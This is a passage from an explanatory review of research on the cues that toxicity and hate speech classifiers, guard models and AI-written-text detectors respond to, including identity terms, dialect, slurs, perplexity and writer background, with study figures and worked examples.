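A different example illustrates the other condition. Suppose that 30% of students who grew up with another language hand in AI-written essays, compared with 10% of other students, and that the detector can recognise traces of a first language. This link might be stable. Suppose also that two essays each have other properties that multiply the odds of AI authorship by nine. The probability of AI authorship is then 79% if the student grew up with another language and 50% otherwise. With a threshold of 70%, the school accuses only the student who grew up with another language, because of what other students with a similar background have done. Using the cue would make the detector more accurate on average, so no accuracy test would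 reveal this problem.

Whether a cue is acceptable depends on the decision it is used for. A student accused of cheating should be able to answer the evidence, which is hard when the evidence is a spacing pattern nobody can see, even if the pattern is reliable. A school that only wants to estimate how many of its essays were AI-written is not accusing anyone, so it could reasonably use the spacing pattern too.

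## What do toxicity and hate speech classifiers respond to?

Toxicity and hate speech classifiers respond to the names of social groups, topics that happened to be common in their training data, dialect, and slurs and swear words regardless of how people use them. Researchers established most of this between 2017 and 2021, using classifiers far smaller than today's language models and a few datasets from Wikipedia and Twitter. Newer models still make many of the same mistakes, though the larger ones make some of them less often.

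### Identity terms

Jigsaw, the Alphabet company behind Perspective API, found that its early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Annotators labeled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so these figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

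The imbalance was much larger for some terms than for others. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. "Black" and "white" were only slightly more common in toxic comments, "feminist" was equally common in both, and "bisexual" was less common in toxic comments.

To measure the effect on a classifier, the team wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with many identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences for each group differed only in the identity term, so a classifier that ignored the terms would make the same errors for every group.

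They then corrected the training data by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network had learned to use length as well. The average AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, it fell to 0.946, so the improvement did not come from having more data. They also added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The correction reduced this total by 29%, but the rates still differed considerably between terms.

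The ordinary test set did not reveal the improvement: the AUC there was 0.960 before the correction and 0.959 after it.

Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect of uneven scores depends on how a website uses them. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write the word "gay" find it harder to take part. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

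### Topics and authors

Words other than identity terms can also come to predict abuse by accident. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), no more than 3% of tweets are harmful, so researchers usually find them by searching for particular words or topics. Those words or topics can then become shortcuts.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared two datasets of tweets. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy built the first in 2016 by searching Twitter for 17 terms, and many of its roughly 16,000 tweets were about whether women were suited to commenting on football. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published the second in 2018. They started with a random sample and added tweets that were likely to be abusive. In the Founta dataset, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse were swear words, insults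 and two forms of the n-word. In the Waseem dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver".

A classifier trained on the Waseem dataset learned to associate football and sport with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues gave it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, and it labeled 70% of them abusive. They read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. The classifier therefore flagged at least 68% of the harmless tweets, even if it caught every abusive one.

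Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 80.5 to 74.7 (out of 100), a large drop for so few words, though most of the performance remained. Some of that remaining performance may have come from other shortcuts, since the team looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive ones. Authorship was another possible shortcut. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the style and favorite subjects of three accounts.

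Performance on other datasets gives a better idea of how much the classifier had learned about abuse. Its score fell to between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. The Founta dataset and a large collection of Wikipedia comments both started from a random sample, and classifiers trained on them scored about 85 and 86 on each other's data, close to the 87 and 88 they had reached on their own. The bias that made football a sign of abuse was therefore not present in every dataset. High scores were also easier to reach on these two datasets because about three quarters of their abusive posts contained an openly abusive word.

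Such differences may come more from the source of the text than from the sampling method. Garg and colleagues describe a later experiment that applied both kinds of sampling to a single dataset, and report that the source mattered more.

### African American English

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used this pair to illustrate a pattern that they then looked for in two Twitter datasets. These were the Founta dataset and a dataset published by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017, which contains about 25,000 tweets found with Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms.

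The team estimated the probability that a tweet was in African American English using a language model that other researchers had trained on tweets with known locations and census data about who lived there. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Its correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset was 0.14, but fell to 0.05 when the team left out tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form many Black Americans use casually. The other two correlations did not depend on any single word.

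Classifiers trained on these datasets flagged harmless tweets much more often when they were in the dialect than when they were in white-aligned English (language typical of white users). The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset mislabeled 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. For the label "abusive" in the Founta dataset, the false positive rates were 26% for the dialect and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

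The first of these classifiers was nevertheless more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). It could combine high accuracy with a high false positive rate because nearly all the dialect tweets in the Davidson dataset were labeled "offensive", so calling nearly every one of them offensive gives very good accuracy. Given the 5.7% error rate on these tweets and the 46% false positive rate, at most about 12% of them were not labeled offensive.

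The team also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The Davidson classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 39% for tweets in the dialect and 19% for white-aligned tweets. When the team grouped users by the race they reported in a survey, the averages were closer, at 20% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. Many Black users do not write in the dialect, or do so only sometimes.

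The wider evidence on Perspective was weaker than the pair of sentences suggests. Perspective's scores correlated with the dialect at 0.45 in the Founta dataset and 0.31 in the Davidson dataset, but at only 0.06 in random tweets. Both datasets contain an unusually high share of abusive tweets, so they may exaggerate how much dialect affects the scores of everyday posts.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) extended the comparison to five datasets. They trained simple classifiers that used only sequences of one to three words, then ran them on tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with Black or with white Americans. The table shows the share of tweets given each label, except "spam" and the racism labels, which the classifiers almost never assigned.

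| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

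Part of the gap comes from particular words. The n-word with a final "a" appeared in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The Davidson classifier labeled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets containing the word as "hate speech", compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones, the reverse of the overall gap. But because the word was 15 times as common in Black-aligned tweets, it accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of the 3-point gap in the table. It also accounts for nearly two fifths of the gap for the label "hateful" in the Founta dataset.

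Some differences remained when Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets hateful. They suspect that more innocuous features of the dialect also contributed, but they did not examine which ones. Dialect can also overlap with topic. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with African American English.

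Some of the bias may come from the annotators. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third also saw the likely race of its author. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those who saw the likely race. Workers who saw the race were also less likely to be offended themselves, but seeing the dialect made no significant difference to this.

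The experiment cannot show that information about the speaker was enough to change the ratings, because the instructions for the second and third versions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from African American English. As the team acknowledges, some workers may have followed this advice or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. Still, the result suggests that a classifier trained on ordinary crowd labels would learn to treat the dialect as more offensive than annotators do when they know more about it.

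### Slurs, swearing and playful insults

In collected tweets, it is hard to separate a word's effect on a classifier from the effect of whatever usually appears with it. Functional tests avoid this problem by using short sentences, each written to check one ability. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

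The best-known set of such tests is *HateCheck* (2020), by Paul Röttger and colleagues. They chose 29 abilities to test after interviewing people who work against online hate at nonprofit organizations. The hateful sentences target seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Other sentences share words with hateful ones but are clearly not hateful, such as those that quote hate speech to condemn it. The team wrote many of the sentences from templates, and five annotators checked each sentence.

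In one test suite, two BERT-type classifiers and two commercial moderation services each classified 98% to 100% of harmless swearing cases correctly, but only 18.5% to 39.5% of cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves without hostility. The suite also includes the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you", which a classifier that relies on the word "queer" will treat alike.

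*HateCheck* attributes such errors to simple keyword rules, for instance that a slur is always hateful. But keyword rules alone don't explain why slurs caused false alarms and swear words did not. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that the training data explains the difference. People often swear for emphasis, so the data contains many harmless examples, and a classifier can learn that a swear word alone is weak evidence of hate. Friendly uses of slurs are much rarer in the data, particularly when researchers found the posts by searching for slurs. If 98 of every 100 training posts with a certain slur are hateful, a classifier that flags all 100 makes only two errors.

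One of the commercial services classified every case of harmless swearing correctly, but it rarely labeled anything hateful, so its score doesn't show that it could distinguish harmless swearing from hate. It did flag most of the reclaimed slurs, so slurs were evidently among the few things it responded to.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, ran a toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. Linguists who study LGBTQ speech call the friendly exchange of insults "mock impoliteness" and describe it as a way of learning to cope with hostility. A scorer that responds only to the insulting words cannot detect this purpose.

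The high toxicity scores for friendly jokes among drag queens are better evidence of a mistake than the comparison with white nationalists. That comparison is memorable, but a toxicity score is supposed to measure rudeness, not extremism, so a white nationalist who writes politely can correctly receive a low score.

### Do newer models respond to the same cues?

Many newer moderation tools are guard models, which are language models further trained to judge whether text is safe. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) compared older classifiers with two guard models, the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3.

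Researchers completed each of 333 sentence templates from HateCheck with seven different groups, which gave 2,331 sentences. Every model gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people, even though only the group differed between versions of a sentence. The largest shift, nearly 34 points out of 100 for Black people, came from a classifier whose developers had tried to reduce such effects. The larger version of Llama Guard was less sensitive to the group than the smaller one.

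When a classifier gives a group higher scores, it catches more of the hatred directed at that group but also flags more harmless posts about it. Jin and colleagues tested how this affected decisions using a second set of sentences, which GPT-3.5 had written to resemble real posts. Perspective missed 45% of the hateful posts about disabled people, 42% of those about immigrants and 38% of those about women, but only 3% of those about Black people. The larger Llama Guard missed 7%, 21%, 17% and 2%, respectively. Of the posts it flagged about Black people, 12% were harmless, compared with 1% or fewer for every other group.

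The posts about each group differed in more than the group's name, so some may have been harder to judge. The models were more accurate on posts that expressed intense stereotypes than on posts that expressed mild ones. They also tended to label harmless posts as hate when they expressed negative emotions, including posts that condemned hate speech or expressed sadness about it.

In a more recent test, Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, covering eleven languages in all. All three researchers are connected with Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behavior online, and they argue that moderation should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. The table gives the English results. Harmless look-alikes are sentences that share words with hate speech, such as reclaimed slurs, harmless swearing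 and replies that quote hate. Implicit hate contains no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The word list gives no score, so its entry in the last column is the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of sentence.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Multilingual toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
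| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

The guard models were clearly better at telling implicit hate from harmless look-alikes, while the toxicity classifier did little better than chance. Yet even PolyGuard was much less accurate than individual annotators, who averaged 99% across the two kinds of sentence. That standard is demanding because the English tests include only sentences on which most annotators agreed.

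PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences than the word list did, although it had the highest AUC. Its threshold was low enough to catch almost all the implicit hate, but many harmless sentences also scored above it. A high false positive rate can therefore come from a low threshold as well as from reliance on words. The rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as "unsafe", and the table counts only "unsafe". If both labels counted, the smaller version would have flagged between 78% and 85% of the English look-alikes.

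The problem with reclaimed slurs has shrunk less than one might expect from the overall figures. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of them, compared with between 60% and 82% for the four systems in the original HateCheck study. The 52% figure applies only to English, because *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) left out these tests, which have no direct equivalents in most of its languages. The same model also flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to oppose it.

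These comparisons probably don't represent the best moderation available. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech on social media, and all of them are small by current standards. But the English tests have been public since the original study, so the models may have seen some of the sentences in training, which would make their results look better. Neither study tested a general language model prompted to act as a moderator, and neither measured the effect of dialect separately. Larger models did better in both the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, which suggests that even larger ones would rely less on individual words. The results don't show how much less, or whether those models would treat African American English more fairly.

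### Are these cues evidence of toxicity?

Many of these cues arguably do indicate toxicity. In the Founta dataset, the words that best predicted abuse were mostly insults, and a moderation system that ignored them would miss a great deal of abuse. Even "gay" was informative on Wikipedia, where more than half the comments containing it were toxic. Davidson and colleagues had no reliable labels for the two groups of tweets they compared, and they concede that the gaps they measured could reflect real differences in how often the tweets in each group were abusive.

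Real differences in abuse would have to be very large to explain the gaps. The Founta classifier labeled 17.8% of the Black-aligned tweets abusive and 8.0% of the white-aligned ones. For real abuse to account for the whole gap, at least 9.8% of the Black-aligned tweets would have to be abusive. Founta et al. estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive. This Twitter-wide average cannot rule out a higher rate in one group, but it suggests that most of the flags in both groups were false alarms and that Black-aligned tweets received more of them.

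How strongly a word indicates toxicity also depends on where people use it. The figures from Dixon and colleagues imply that "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones on the Wikipedia discussion pages. Suppose that on a forum for gay men the word appears in 30% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones. The word should then multiply the odds of toxicity by only 1.5 on that forum. A classifier that still multiplies them by 13 is using a cue with some real value but giving it far too much weight.

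For many sentences, a classifier's decision should not depend on how often a word appears in hate speech. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless however often other people use "queer" as an insult, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. The argument that word frequency is informative is stronger for short or ambiguous posts.

Dialect can be evidence that a message is harmless. A Black speaker who uses the n-word with a final "a" is usually not attacking anyone, while the same word from a white stranger may well be hostile. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers who knew the likely dialect of a tweet were less inclined to see it as offensive. A classifier that ignored dialect would not penalize it, but would also lose information that could help identify a friendly use of a slur.

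## What do detectors of AI-written text respond to?

A detector of AI-written text usually has to judge where a text came from by its wording alone. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Others learn from labeled examples which patterns separate AI-written text from human writing. People can write predictable or polished prose too, so both kinds of detector may flag human writing because of its style. How often this happens ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the detector and the kind of text.

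### Three families of detector

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three families. The first uses statistics about tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the text it generates consists mostly of probable ones. These detectors run a text through a language model and measure how probable its tokens are, or how high they rank among the model's candidates. Text made up of probable tokens gets a high score for being AI-written.

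The second family compares probabilities instead of using them directly. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the tokens in the text are more probable than alternatives the model might have generated in their place. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related language models.

The third family consists of trained classifiers, like those used for toxicity. OpenAI released one in 2019 to recognize text written by its model GPT-2. RADAR was trained on AI-written text that a second program had paraphrased to hide its origin. The commercial detector Pangram also belongs to this family.

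Only a trained classifier can learn a shortcut from its training data. Researchers chose the cue for the other two families of detectors, but that cue can still be a shortcut.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the first step is to average the negative logarithms of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

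H = −(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity is exp(H), where H is what Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) call the entropy of the text in *Different Time, Different Language*. Perplexity rises with entropy, so both rank texts in the same order. A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicted the text as well as if there had been four equally likely candidates at every step.

Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to two sentences of four tokens each.

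| Sentence | Probability of each token | Product | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you very much | 1/16, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/256 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Goats distrust wet stairs | 1/4,096, 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64 | about 1 in 69 billion | 6.24 | 512 |

Language learners' writing can have higher or lower perplexity than a native speaker's, because learners often make grammatical errors, which raise perplexity, and have a small vocabulary, which lowers it. For example, if a learner writes "Thank you very many", and the model gives "many" a probability of 1/4,096 where it gave "much" 1/2, the perplexity of the sentence rises from 4 to about 27. If a learner describes a room as "big" (probability 1/8) where a fluent writer would use "cavernous" (1/512), the perplexity of a four-token sentence falls by a factor of 2.8.

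Entropy also varies with the kind of text. Al Ali and colleagues used a small Llama model to measure the entropy of Czech texts. In a collection of mostly news and magazine articles, the average was 3.30 for human-written texts and 2.14 for imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A threshold of 2.72, halfway between the two, would separate nearly all of them. But Wikipedia articles written by people averaged 2.40, and thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so the same threshold would label most of them AI-written.

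Binoculars tries to correct for this by dividing a text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how well one model's predictions match another's at the same points in the text (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Suppose a person's formulaic thank-you note has a perplexity and a cross-perplexity of 6, while an AI-written essay on an odd subject has a perplexity of 12 and a cross-perplexity of 16. A detector that used perplexity alone would rate the note as more likely to be AI-written, because its perplexity is lower. Binoculars would rate the essay as more likely to be AI-written, because its ratio is 0.75 and the note's is 1.

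### Essays by learners of English

The best-known finding about these detectors is that they often flag non-native English speakers' writing as AI-generated, and low perplexity became the leading explanation. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. In the published version of the study, the average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

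The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. To test whether word choice was responsible, the team asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate for those essays rose from 5% to 57%.

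The fall in flagged TOEFL essays is stronger evidence than the rise in flagged American essays. Rewriting added AI-written wording to the TOEFL essays, yet the detectors flagged far fewer of them. The American essays also contained ChatGPT's wording after they were rewritten, so a detector that flagged them may have been partly right.

The same weakness made the detectors easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admissions essays, and the most successful detector caught all of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13% of them.

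The gap between the two sets of essays does not show which cue caused it. The writers had different first languages, but they also differed in age and wrote about different subjects for different purposes, and their essays came from different collections. Any of these differences could affect a detector's score. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments, but a median over comparisons like this one cannot separate the effect of language background from the effects of the other differences between the groups.

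### The same documents before and after editing

Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each document before and after editing. They used 135,389 documents that non-native writers had sent to the editing company Wordvice between 2018 and 2025, about half for academic editing and more than a third for admissions. Native-speaking editors had corrected each one. The company let them use AI tools to find grammatical slips but not to rewrite text. Because the author and the content stayed the same, differences between the two versions' scores come from the editing.

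The team ran 13 publicly available detectors at their default settings, converted their scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged any document that scored above 0.5. The table covers the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, when few if any writers could have used ChatGPT.

| Detector | Family | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four detectors | Token statistics | 99.6–100% | 99.7–100% | +0.001 to +0.017 |
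| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.038 |
| LastDE+ | Comparison | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.031 |
| DiVeye | Comparison | 2.1% | 0.9% | +0.013 |
| BiScope | Comparison | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.021 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Comparison | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.003 |
| Binoculars | Comparison | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.003 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.018 |
| RADAR | Classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.044 |
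| MAGE | Classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.130 |

The paper also gives a second set of rates for the same years. RADAR's rates in this set differ from those in the first by as much as 16 percentage points, but they also range from 0% to 100%.

The false positive rates near 100% mostly reflect the choice of threshold. For the detector that uses average log-likelihood, the threshold score of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148, so almost any fluent text would count as AI-written, whoever wrote it. The original documents had an average score of 0.97, which corresponds to a perplexity somewhere in the twenties. A threshold set on suitable examples would give a much lower false positive rate, so the 100% figure is poor evidence about token statistics as a cue.

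The changes in score are more informative because they do not depend on the threshold. Ten of the 13 detectors gave the edited versions higher average scores, and three gave them lower ones. Scores rose for all four token-statistics detectors, as expected if the editors made the text more predictable by removing mistakes. MAGE's scores fell the most. Paid editing therefore made MAGE less likely to falsely flag a writer's text as AI-written, but made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to do so.

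Most of the detectors rated the unedited writing of non-native speakers as slightly more human than the corrected version. This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, but the editors changed the range of vocabulary very little. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the number of different words divided by the total number of words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412. The study therefore tests the effect of correcting mistakes more than the effect of a limited vocabulary.

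Heavier editing had larger effects. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes, and Park and colleagues consider the changes large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents and sells the service under study, so the company has an interest in the results. The team tested no commercial detectors. They also included no AI-written texts, so Binoculars may have reached its false positive rate of 0.1% by letting many AI-written texts through.

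When a language model edits a person's writing, the correct label depends on whether "AI-written" refers to the ideas or the wording. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that the detector GPTZero gave human-written abstracts an average AI probability of 55.5% after Gemini 2.0 Pro polished them and 19.8% after ChatGPT o1 did. The ideas in these abstracts came from people and some of the wording from a model, so a flag is not clearly a mistake.

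### Learners of Czech

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison between native and non-native writers in Czech. They collected 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 essays of similar length by schoolchildren who were native speakers. The learners' essays had higher average entropy (3.48 compared with 3.19), which corresponds to perplexities of about 32 and 24. With the same method, the English essays from the 2023 study showed the opposite pattern, with an entropy of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones.

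The team's explanation is that mistakes outweigh limited vocabulary in Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong than English. They examined individual tokens and found that misspelled and ungrammatical words did receive lower probabilities. Essays by more advanced learners also had lower entropy, at 2.97, though this was still slightly above the 2.85 for older native pupils. With only 29 essays in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

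They then tested three detectors for bias. The first, a simple classifier that used word frequencies, flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the native children's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The second was RobeCzech, a Czech language model that the team had trained further as a detector. At first it seemed biased against the learners, flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the native children's. But the native children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, characters that look like ordinary spaces but keep two words on the same line. When the team replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6% of the native children's essays, a higher share than of the learners'. The non-breaking space did not occur in the training data, so the detector cannot have learned to associate that character with human writing. Al Ali and colleagues suspect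 that it had learned to treat any rare token as a sign of human writing. After they retrained it on texts containing random characters and spaces, it flagged 32.6% of the learners' essays and 37.7% of the native children's.

The third detector was Plagramme, a commercial product whose developer gave the team access. It flagged 2 of 100 essays by the learners and 1 of 100 by the native children.

Al Ali and colleagues conclude that none of the three detectors was systematically biased against non-native writers. This result means little for the two detectors they built, because both flagged many thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. The word-frequency classifier flagged 80% of them, and even the retrained RobeCzech flagged 35%. Plagramme, the third detector, is a better test of bias because it made few mistakes on any of the human-written Czech texts.

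Plagramme did much worse on the English essays from the 2023 study. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That rate is far below the earlier average of 61.3%. Its scores had almost no correlation with the entropy of these essays, so low perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap between the two groups.

### Autistic writers and other groups

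Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, sometimes because readers found their writing formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector would make the same mistake. They ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums.

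The posts from the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others. After adjustment for perplexity, sentence length and other measured differences, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums. Perplexity was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so it cannot explain why the detector flagged more of them.

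The difference is five extra flags per thousand posts, measured with a single detector that was already years old. Chambers and Kelley knew only where each person had posted, not who was autistic, and they suspect that this uncertainty made the measured gap smaller than the real one. But the forums also discuss different subjects, so a detector could produce the same gap by responding to subject rather than to autistic people's style.

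The kind of text may matter far more than who wrote it. At a threshold of 0.5, a version of the same OpenAI detector flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts but 92.7% of the original documents in the editing study. Perhaps formal prose looks much more like GPT-2's output than Reddit posts do. But such a large gap is hard to explain by style alone, so the two teams may also have processed the detector's output differently.

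In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) compared texts from 41 groups, defined by ethnicity, dialect, age, school grade, political leaning and other characteristics. Their benchmark contains 208,166 pairs, each a human-written text and an AI rewrite of it. They ran four openly available detectors on it, including RADAR and a trained classifier called Desklib. All three researchers work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly.

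The paper does not make clear which class its recall figures refer to. Desklib's figures are mostly consistent if recall on human-written texts means the share correctly classified as human. On that reading, Desklib flagged as AI-written 23% of school essays by students who were still learning English and 15% of essays by other students. RADAR's rates were 37% and 35%. Desklib's false positive rates for Black, white and Hispanic students were between 13% and 15%. The rate for American Indian students was 35%, but that group had only 184 texts.

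Desklib's results also varied by dialect. It flagged 80% of texts in African American English, 74% in Singaporean English and 65% in Standard American English. The texts came from different collections, so the gaps may partly reflect the sources rather than the dialects. The 65% rate for Standard American English also shows that Desklib is unreliable on short, informal writing in general, although it did fairly well on school essays.

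### Recent commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, for whom any flag is almost certainly a mistake, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% and Pangram for 0.3%. The rates per essay were lower. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test such as the TOEFL.

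These rates depend on a strict definition of a flag. The team counted only high-confidence "AI" labels from GPTZero and "AI" labels from Pangram, a definition they chose after checking which ones gave few false positives on these same applications. When they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and lower confidence levels, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. With so few false positives, a small gap between groups would be hard to detect, though a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector.

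Even here, something other than the applicants' wording affected the results. When the team removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files, 1,015 essays (2.7%) changed label, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The team did not report which parts of the files caused the changes.

Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram 4, a newer version, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. A smaller model that the company released openly flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. The team had set the smaller model's threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on standard test texts, but in the full collection of early web pages the rate was 4.5% on pages in English only and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was responding to site templates (the menus and standard phrases that a site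 repeats on every page).

The open Pangram model and Binoculars also made mistakes on the same pages about as often as chance would predict. Of 1.77 million early web pages that were at least partly in English, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, compared with about 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two detectors that both relied heavily on predictable wording should have agreed more often. This is good evidence that Pangram, the trained classifier, and Binoculars, the comparison method, were responding to different cues.

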